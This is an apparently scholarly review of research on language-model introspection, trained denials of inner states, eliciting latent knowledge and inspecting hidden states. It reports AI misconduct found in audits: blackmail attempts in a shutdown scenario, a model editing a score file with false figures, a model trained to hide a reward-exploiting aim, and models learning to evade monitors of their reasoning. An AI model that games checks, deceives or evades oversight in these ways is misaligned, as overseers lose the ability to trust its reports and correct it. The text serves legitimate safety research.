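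The lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Some of what it places outside the J-space may therefore be reportable. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on an openly available model.

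### Unspoken thoughts in audits

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to check models for bad behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

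The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), and the share in which it wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test therefore only partly explains why it behaved well, since the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

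The model usually mentioned this recognition in its reasoning, so it was not a hidden state. Much of what the lens finds is unspoken, but the model might report it if asked. For example, Opus 4.5 received made-up search results saying that Anthropic had closed one of its research teams, and it left the results out of its answer. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", a term for text planted to manipulate a model. The model seems to have distrusted the results without saying so.

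Other cases look more like concealment. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a task that involved improving a system's performance score. The model edited the file that held the score instead of improving the system. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. This is some evidence that the model represented what it was doing as deceptive. But the researchers do not say that it sincerely denied this when asked, so the case may be closer to a lie than to self-deception.

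A cleaner test uses a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the automated judges that developers use to score answers, and to hide this aim from users. On ordinary requests, such as multiplying 17 by 23, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the model's top words. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the secret aim. The result shows that the lens can detect a secret, but not that models develop such secrets on their own, since this model was trained to conceal its aim.

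Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to have objections it did not voice. The researchers asked it to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. It may have been suppressing a disagreement, or just continuing the text consistently. Asking the model afterwards whether it agreed with its answer could help distinguish these explanations.

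Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all deceptive thinking would show up this way. If Claude can count characters without using its J-space, a model with enough practice might learn to deceive without using it either.

### How far the human comparison goes

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the search for the J-space. In their theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a "global workspace", which makes it available to all these processes, including the ones that produce speech. This is why people can report only some of what their brains are doing.

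Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space does much the same job. It is small, supports flexible reasoning, and is not needed for routine tasks. They believe people have genuine introspection, but mostly of slow, step-by-step thinking, and they suspect Claude's access to itself has similar limits. They add that researchers have not yet documented this well.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe several differences between people and language models. People can hold only three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space holds about 25 patterns, although many of these are aspects of the same idea. Brain circuits keep information active by passing signals round in loops, but a language model processes each piece of text in a single pass through its layers. Claude also has no body, and conversations do not change its connections. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is expert but not wholly independent,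 because they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which added experiments at their suggestion.

In one of those experiments, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either France or a different country. When the researchers removed the pattern for "France" from the earlier J-space layers, Claude could still name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. Claude needed a reportable representation of the word to avoid saying it. If the same is true of other secrets, a model that deliberately withholds something may have to represent it in the part of its activity that the lens can read.

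## Language models: reports suppressed by training

Many assistants answer questions about their inner life with a stock sentence such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings." A model that has learned this answer may give it regardless of its internal states, so some denials could come from habit rather than a lack of introspective access. Researchers have traced where these denials come from and tested what models report when the habit is weaker.

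### Where the denials come from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tracked how two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, describe themselves at successive stages of training. The usual denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge text collections used in initial training, but common in the much smaller set of sample conversations used in post-training. Training on these conversations made the model talk like an AI by default, and later training on preferred answers suppressed its remaining claims to the contrary.

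People chose each sample conversation, unlike the individual sentences in a vast collection of web pages, but they had no way of checking the model's internal states. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness, like a trained claim to be conscious, is evidence about the training data and not about the model's mind. Most of the habit disappeared when the prompt left out the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak. However, the largest of these models had only 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have.

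*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models from more than 25 providers deny having preferences or experiences. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model said what creative-writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to that prompt, and then described the quality of its thinking during the task. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and, at the end, denied having experiences in 18.0%. Models that denied having preferences were about four to six times as likely to later deny having experiences.

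Denial rates varied widely between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time and experiences 85% of the time. These differences suggest that training is responsible, but DeTure did not test this by changing any model's training.

DeTure argues that these models misrepresent themselves, since they deny having preferences and then choose a prompt. But choosing a prompt doesn't seem enough to show a preference, since someone asked by a magician to pick a card will pick one without preferring it to the others. DeTure acknowledges that the study measures whether a model's statements fit its behaviour, not whether they are true.

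### A circuit that answers "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used concept injection to find out how a model produces a denial. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model. They injected each of 500 concepts 100 times and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

Gemma detected 38% of the injections, with no false positives. Its success depended heavily on the concept. It detected "garlic" every time but never detected 63 others, including "silk" and "mirrors". After one injection of "mirrors", it answered that nothing was there and then commented on the limits of self-perception, so the concept had apparently influenced its answer even though Gemma did not report it.

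The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. They found a circuit that works in three steps:

1. Just after the injection, features called evidence carriers become more active. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.
2. The evidence carriers turn down "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model towards answering "No".
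3. If the gates become quiet enough, the model can answer "Yes".

Macar and colleagues tested whether the gates affect the answer by injecting concepts while holding the main gates at the level they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the activity of an injected trial without injecting a concept, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore cause part of the effect, but other parts of the network must contribute.

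When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept in 46.2% of trials with the gates held at their normal level and in 57.7% with the gates left alone. So even with the gates held, the model often had information about the concept that it left out when it answered "No."

Many of the gates respond to text that leads up to negative answers of any kind, so they seem to implement a general default of answering no unless there is enough evidence for yes. Such a default can suppress a report, but it need not be a form of concealment.

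### Removing refusal

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can find a pattern linked to refusing by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this pattern makes the model refuse less often. Macar and colleagues suspected that models had learned to deny having thoughts much as they had learned to refuse, so they removed the pattern from Gemma and repeated the experiment. They used a weaker injection because strong ones made the altered model incoherent.

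| Gemma's answer | Original model | Refusal pattern removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injected concept | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected the concept and named it | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Claimed to detect one when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The altered model's higher detection rate might only reflect a greater readiness to say "yes". If the change had turned a random share of the model's "no" answers into "yes", it would have needed to turn about 59% of them (53.0 ÷ 89.2) to raise detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. False alarms would also have risen to about 59%.

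A subtler version of the objection fits the figures much better. Suppose the model has an internal measure of how unusual its activations are, and reports an injection when the measure passes a threshold. If the measure follows a bell curve across trials, as perception researchers often assume, the altered model's results imply that an injection raises it by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. If we keep that figure and raise the threshold until detection falls to 10.8%, false alarms fall to about 0.1%, close to the zero that Macar and colleagues measured in the original model.

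Removing refusal may therefore have changed only how readily the model answers yes. The result still holds, because if lowering the threshold for answering yes is enough to produce mostly correct reports, the model already had the information and training had set the threshold too high.

Further tests suggest that the caution is partly a learned denial of inner states. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal pattern from four other models, and the gap between the rates of detection and false alarms grew in all of them, though only slightly in one. Removing a random pattern of the same size mostly did not widen the gap.

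They also trained five models to prefer one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs. When the preferred answers affirmed having internal states and the others denied it, most of the models detected more injections with few false alarms. Training them to prefer emotional language produced many more false alarms, and training them to hedge had almost no effect. The improvement depended on whether the answers affirmed or denied inner states, not on how introspective they sounded.

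In another experiment, the researchers trained a single fixed pattern to add to Gemma's activations. It raised detection of concepts not used in its training by about 75 percentage points, again without false alarms. Because the pattern was the same on every trial, it could not have contained information about whether there was an injection, so it must have helped the model use information the model already had.

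The gates kept working after the refusal pattern was removed, so the two are different mechanisms. Macar and colleagues suggest that removing refusal may let other evidence through. Learned denial doesn't explain every failure to report, because Ferrara's models still hardly ever named the pain pattern after other researchers had removed the models' trained denial of feelings.

### Training also creates the ability

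Macar and colleagues found that Gemma was worse at detecting injected thoughts before post-training than after it, which is evidence against the idea that post-training merely covered up an older ability. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. Changing its threshold for claiming a detection would not have helped, because its answers contained no information about whether a thought had been injected.

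They looked for the stage of training at which the ability appears in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages. After learning from sample conversations, the model claimed to detect thoughts slightly more often when there was no injection than when there was one. It became better than chance only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

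The ability seems to come from comparing better and worse answers. When the researchers repeated this training stage themselves, detection exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. The advantage fell to 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer counted as better, and training only on the better answers left the model worse than chance. The subject of the answers made less difference. The advantage was 11.5 points without any of the pairs about safety and 14.9 points with only multilingual pairs. So the ability did not depend on lessons about what an AI should say about itself, but nobody yet knows why comparing answers produces it.

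Post-training therefore makes a model able to report an injection, but also teaches it not to. Similarly, a school might teach a boy to tell his feelings apart, but also that boys don't talk about them.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for signs that a model could detect injected concepts despite almost always denying it. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped before asking whether it had detected one. The wording of that exchange was fixed, so the text didn't reveal the injection, and the model could detect it only from what remained of its earlier activations.

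They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting its answers. The table shows the effect of adding a document that summarised Lindsey's results and explained how a model might have access to its earlier states.

| Prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question and document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

An injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. If the document had only made the model more agreeable, "yes" would have become more likely both with and without an injection, and the ratio between the two odds would have stayed roughly the same.

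The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into word scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48 of 64. On trials with an injection, "yes" approached 100% by layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept was present faded in the same final layers. In the best condition, the researchers could read "programming" from the late layers almost every time, but never recovered "cats" or "bread".

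The scores at a middle layer are not answers that the model decided to withhold, even though the late drop looks like recognition followed by suppression. Lederman and Mahowald, who saw a similar drop in two larger models, argue that such readings show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and offer three explanations for the drop, which they did not test. Post-training may penalise unusual claims, the original training text may rarely show an AI introspecting, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar.

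The wording of the question had a large effect. When the researchers correctly described the injection and gave no document, the model's accuracy was 50.1%, where guessing would give 50%. When they vaguely asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, accuracy was between 68% and 84%, and it was highest when they added meaningless filler text. Perhaps mentioning a model's internals triggers a trained denial, which the vague question avoids. But the vague question may also be easier, because an active concept could seem salient to a model that hadn't noticed any interference.

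Other results fit learned denial less well. The document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some factual questions on which it was uncertain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, but hardly affected its answers to obvious questions. Part of the effect may therefore come from injections pushing the model away from "no" whenever it is uncertain.

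### Claims of consciousness

No one knows whether a model is conscious, which makes its denials much harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven commercial models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was. Depending on the model, 66% to 100% of the answers described an experience. Under three comparison prompts, including one about the history of Rome, six of the models almost never described one, but the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, often did.

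Berg and colleagues then identified features in Llama 3.3 70B that seemed to represent deception and role-play, and weakened or strengthened them while the model followed the same instruction. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they weakened these features, and in 16% when they strengthened them. If its claims to be conscious were role-play, we would expect strengthening the role-play features to produce more of these claims. The researchers suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

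The paper gives two further reasons to take this seriously. Weakening the features did not make the model produce violent or sexual material, so it apparently didn't remove the general effects of post-training. The model also answered 44% of tricky factual questions truthfully with the features weakened, compared with 20% with them strengthened. However, both figures come from altered models, so the gap might only show that strengthening the features makes the answers worse.

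Strengthening the features may also have changed what the model talked about, just as injecting "bread" can make a model mention bread. In one of its denials, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". Llama seems to have been pushed toward the topic of deception here, so we can learn little from this denial about whether its usual denials are deceptive.

The effect occurred only after the instruction to focus on focusing. Under the comparison prompts, Llama never claimed to have an experience, whichever way the researchers changed the features. Berg and colleagues think this shows that the state arises only when a model attends to itself. A sceptic can answer that the instruction leads Llama to use the language of meditation, and that weakening the role-play features removes any sign that it is performing. Berg and colleagues accept that a model might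 imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play.

Another study supports the idea that interventions like this can change a model's general outlook. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removed a pattern linked to safety training. The model became more willing to attribute a mind to itself, but also to animals, other chatbots, technology and parts of nature, and it expressed more spiritual and supernatural beliefs. A model can't introspect the mind of a river, so its new answers about rivers did not come from better introspection. The change in outlook may also explain its new answers about itself.

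### A control that could decide

When researchers inject a concept into a model, they can compare its answers with those from trials in which they inject nothing. They can't switch off a model's experience, if it has any, so they can't tell which of its claims to be conscious are correct and which are false alarms. But they could use Berg and colleagues' intervention in concept-injection experiments, and also ask the altered model about other minds.

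| What the intervention changes | Reports of real injections | False alarms | Minds attributed to animals and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to say yes | More | More, by a similar amount | More |
| The model's persona or outlook | Little change in accuracy | Little change, or more | More |
| A learned barrier to reporting | More | Few | Little change |

If weakening the deception features produced the pattern in the last row, that would be good evidence that these features interfere with self-reports. It wouldn't show that the model's claims to be conscious are true, because the features might block correct reports about injected concepts while those claims came from human writing.

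The form of the question also matters here. In one version of their test, Singh and colleagues had models choose between three numbered answers, so a tendency to say yes would not help them answer.

A good control should also measure the state before asking about it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, including happiness and interest, in eight models and compared the probes' readings with the models' ratings of themselves. Even where readings and ratings were clearly related, readings taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while readings taken after it explained 13.6%. Asking the question had changed the state, and a question about the length of the last answer changed it just as much.

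The ratings were not very specific either, since they followed the state being rated more closely than any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. If weakening a trained denial uncovers a hidden state, the model's reports should follow the level that state had before the question, and more closely than they follow other states.

### Three things called concealment

A model with a trained habit of denial answers "no" to a certain kind of question regardless of its internal state. Šekrst traced such denials in small models to their training data, and Macar and colleagues showed that denial can suppress correct reports of injected concepts.

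A rewarded false report is one that training favours over a true report about the same state. To identify one, researchers have to know what state the model is in and that a true report would have lowered its score. A model's denial of experience would qualify if the model had experiences, but none of these studies shows that it does. When Gemma denies that a concept was injected, its report is false, but its developers probably didn't score it on such reports. It more likely learned the denial from training on other questions. Researchers have deliberately trained models to keep a secret, which shows that training can produce rewarded false reports, but not how often ordinary training does.

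A model could also withhold information in pursuit of a goal. It would have to represent the information, have an aim that disclosure would harm, and stay silent for that reason. None of the experiments with injected concepts shows this, and Gemma has no obvious reason to hide a thought about silk. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might miss strategic behaviour. An investigator could test for it by injecting the same concepts and telling the model on some trials that reporting one will lead to retraining. If the model reported fewer concepts on those trials than on the others, while still detecting them internally, it would probably be withholding them for a purpose.

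A trained habit of denying a state counts as strategic only if the reward for denying it helps explain why the state is hidden. Injected concepts don't meet this condition, because hiding them never earned the model a better score. Feelings could, if models have any, because developers have rewarded models for denying them. But a model with no feelings would have earned the same reward for the same denial, so the reward isn't evidence that models have feelings to hide.

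## Inspecting a system whose states are hidden by complexity

If a model's states are hidden only because they are hard to describe, inspecting the model is like translating tablets in an unknown script. An archaeologist may never manage to read them, but the people who wrote them were not trying to hide their meaning from him, and each new tablet gives him more evidence.

When complexity hides a model's states, an inspector can usually expect that errors in the model's self-reports won't systematically favour it. Better tools and more data should help, because nothing in the model counteracts them. Training the model to describe itself may also help, as it did with Ferrara's pain pattern. If a probe finds a state that is absent according to the model's self-report, the inspector should check both, since either could be wrong.

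However, a system with nothing to hide can still mislead people, and its mistakes can even come to favour it.

### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information it has that people cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system runs the machinery using a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

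Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly predict what a rigged camera would show unless it represented the rigging in some way. The owner wants to access that information by asking whether the diamond is still in the room.

The predictor's concepts may not match hers. She thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating would mean searching all the points for the diamond and choosing which of her descriptions fits.

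Developers add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as thefts in full view of the camera, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information about the room into human concepts. It might also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions.

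| What happens | Footage | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A robber rigs the camera and takes it | Diamond | None that anyone can trust | Absent | Present |

The developers can train only on cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. If people label 1,000 such cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. But labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel ten of the cases, the simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 990.

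The simulator ignores the predictor's information about the room because no training case required it to use that information, which fits the argument from lack of demand. Its false reports are not attempts to mislead. If a fault in the camera made a safe diamond look stolen, it would report a theft.

Even so, the reporter's mistakes can come to favour the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 would keep the diamond safe and 900 would lose it. The reporter misjudges 2% of each kind, so it calls 98 of the good plans and 18 of the bad ones safe. If the system carries out only those 116 plans, 18 of them, or about 16%, will lose the diamond. All the reporter's mistakes about these plans make a bad plan look safe, although it was equally likely to misjudge either kind. An inspector who wants to know whether the reporter's errors favour the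 system should therefore test it on plans chosen at random, not on plans it has already called safe.

### Attempts to tell them apart

One remedy is to collect harder cases. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool a colleague, and then label the result, since she knows what she did. A reporter that simulated her colleague would get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulated a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right. This second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

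AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues compare a program that only predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does, and the second might need much more computation.

Another remedy is to favour reporters with a particular internal structure. A penalty for complexity, however, could favour the simulator over the translator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but it doesn't grow more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, whereas the translator does.

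In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but described counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One proposal involved a series of imagined robbers who each cover the camera faster than the last. When one finally covers it between two frames, the simulator's answer jumps from "absent" to "present", although the theft has barely changed. Developers could penalise such jumps, but an honest translator's answers might jump too, because a small change in the predictor's activations might represent a large change in the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

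These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Ordinary training might often produce a translator anyway. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works no matter how training shapes the predictor, so they reject a proposal once they can describe one plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

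*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link facts about the world, the information an agent receives, its decision and its reward. In the main example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Whether the sun was shining is a latent fact for the developers, meaning that they have no measurements of it and so cannot base the reward directly on it.

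Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, his answer is honest but not truthful. Under suitable conditions, truthful and honest answers are the same for an agent with enough ability and information, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a good way to get honest ones.

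The difficulty is that an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Let *Y* be the fact in question, *E* the evaluator's best guess about it, and *D* the agent's answer. An agent could learn either of two goals:

- **Honesty:** choose as *D* the most probable value of *Y*, given the agent's information.
- **Simulation:** choose *D* = *E*.

If the evaluator *E* makes no mistakes during training, agents with either goal will give the same answers and earn the same reward. If *E* is wrong in some situation outside training, an agent with the second goal will repeat the mistake, even though it had a perfect record in training. So a training method that might produce any agent with a perfect record might produce this one.

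The result is stronger when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward must then be a simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly. Random mistakes may not have this effect, since the agent cannot learn when they will occur.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training might produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is. Most of the argument depends on the assumption that training is indifferent between all agents with perfect records. Real training probably isn't, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. This could make dishonesty more or less likely, depending on whether honesty or simulation is simpler for the network. The theorem also covers only feedback based on behaviour, so it might not apply if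 developers based feedback on activations. It wouldn't apply to an infallible evaluator either, but no real evaluator is infallible.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Their agent does not have to translate between its variables and the developers', yet it may still learn to simulate the evaluator. So a shared vocabulary would not guarantee honest answers if people could not check them.

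### Teaching a model to describe itself

Researchers can train a model to answer questions about its own workings by taking the training answers from experiments on the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe features of its own activations, using reference descriptions from other tools. They trained several other models to describe the same features, then rated the descriptions of new features from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the reference descriptions.

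Llama scored 76. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size, scored 70, and a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller one. Copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 59, and Llama needed only 0.8% of the training data to score about the same.

Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 77, so this apparent advantage in describing oneself may come from how similar two models are inside. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers better evidence of self-knowledge. A model trained to explain itself explained its current behaviour better than an outside model did. Its explanations also fitted that behaviour better than they fitted the earlier behaviour its training examples were based on.

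Getting better at a task does not seem to make a model better at explaining how it does the task. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on constructed explanations made their self-explanations more faithful in most settings, while training them on the right answers to the tasks often made almost no difference or made the explanations less faithful.

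The problem of the two reporters can recur here, because the reference descriptions also contain mistakes, which a model might learn to copy. Encouragingly, Li and colleagues found that Llama's own descriptions predicted a feature's activity slightly better than the references did.

Another approach accepts that models learn to give answers an evaluator will approve, and tries to change which evaluator they expect. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, had a model judge whether a user had added two numbers correctly, and rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. During training they told the model how easily the evaluator was swayed. Afterwards they told it that the evaluator could not be swayed, and it wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. But in three of the nine runs, the habit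 of agreeing persisted. The experiment also used sums, which anyone can check. In the vault case, a model told to expect a stricter evaluator might answer as if that evaluator were a stricter person, who would still miss tampering that no person can detect.

### States with no short description

Some states may have no human description short enough to be useful. Christiano and colleagues suspect that language models do some of their thinking in ways that "may not have short explanations". Kulveit argued the same about how AlphaGo judges a position. Even for single features, the activity predicted from Li and colleagues' reference descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the real activity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the shortfall may come from the model that turned the descriptions into predictions, but a phrase such as "city names" may also cover only some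 of what a feature responds to. Tools that rely on human words, such as the Jacobian lens, have a similar limit.

But an inspector often doesn't need a full translation. The vault's owner could reject a plan if the reporter's output indicated that the diamond would be gone, even if she couldn't understand how the theft would work.

### Information present and information used

An inspector might bypass the reporter by training a probe to read "diamond present" from the predictor's activations. But a probe can succeed by detecting something else that usually occurs with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but really detects particular words. A probe for the diamond might similarly detect that the footage shows a diamond, and would then make the same mistakes as the human simulator.

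A flexible enough probe can do well by exploiting noise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on random labels. If it learns those almost as well as the real labels, its success with the real ones means little.

Even if the information is in the model, the model may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model had given a wrong answer, a probe still found the correct value in the model's final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate for guessing.

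Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activity corresponding to the objects with activity from another image changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but replacing that activity no longer changed the answer.

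Changing the activations gives a more direct test. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to give false answers about simple facts. They ranked the model's features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

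They then removed small groups of features. On average over five runs, removing features on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers, removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. When they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed, with 12.2% and 8.5% of answers changed. The features that matter mainly to the probe therefore seem to have some influence on the model, but less than their importance to the probe would suggest.

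Christiano and colleagues use a similar test for knowledge. They are more confident that a model knows a fact if a feature of its computation tracks that fact and improves the model's performance. If removing a feature changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since another copy may remain elsewhere in the network.

### When a probe and a report disagree

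Suppose a probe is right about some yes-or-no state 95% of the time, the model's own report is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the probe is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the report is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the two disagree, an inspector who always sides with the probe will therefore be right about 83% of the time (19 ÷ 23).

When a probe and a model's report disagree, a researcher can usually do better by investigating. She can check the probe by training it on random labels, and by testing whether changing the pattern it reads alters the model's behaviour. She can check the report by rewording the question, and by testing whether the answer changes when she changes the model's state. If the disagreement is about whether a diamond is in a vault, she can open the vault.

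Agreement between the probe and the reporter can also mislead her. If people labelled the training examples for both, both may have learned to predict what people would believe. If so, both will indicate that the diamond is present after a robber rigs the camera. Another probe trained on the same labels would add little evidence. She would learn more by testing both on cases where someone secretly moved the diamond and recorded where it went, provided neither had been trained on similar cases.

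## Inspecting a system whose states are hidden strategically

A model can learn to use information without mentioning it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy of it decided which to approve. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch.

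The concealment account doesn't require the model to have planned any of this. Whether or not it did, an inspector faces problems that she would not face if the model's states were merely hard to describe.

### What a penalty for disclosure changes

Errors will cluster where the inspector most wants the truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that she asks a model 1,000 questions about itself. The model answers 95% correctly on the 900 questions where a true answer would not have lowered its score in training, but only 20% correctly on the 100 where it would have. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 87.5%, but it is wrong on 80 of the 100 questions that matter most.

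The same pressure may affect the model's internals, because training adjusts the whole network, not just the part that produces words. Training might add a late block on the report, like the gates that push Gemma towards answering "No". It might also change how the model represents the state, so a tool that used to detect the state could miss it.

A clean probe reading is weak evidence that a model has no secret if training has made secrets harder to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a secret, and a probe flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. It then gives a clean reading to 10 models with secrets and 810 without, so a model with a clean reading has a 1.2% chance of having a secret. If training has reduced the probe's detection rate to 30%, 70 models with secrets get a clean reading, and the chance is 8%, close to the 10% chance before the test.

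Using an inspection tool as a training target can make it unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training can lower the penalty either by removing the deception or by changing it into a form the probe does not detect, and the probe's readings will look the same in both cases. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning eventually learned to hide its intent from the monitor. Training can also produce models that evade monitors of their internal activations. Developers who want to keep trusting a tool should leave it out of training, and should keep a second tool that works differently in reserve in case they have accidentally made the first unreliable.

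### Why a secret leaves traces

Inspection still has an advantage over questioning. A model can output a denial without using the secret, but it can act on the secret only if information about it affects the computation. The loan model had to distinguish nationalities somewhere in its activations to write harsher summaries for applicants of some nationalities, so training could not have removed every trace of nationality without also removing the bias.

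This argument establishes less than it seems to. The information may be in a form the inspector cannot read, or may be active only while the model is using it. Inspection also cannot find what a system never learned. The man who turned up his radio to avoid hearing his engine knock doesn't know about the fault, so inspecting his mind would not reveal it.

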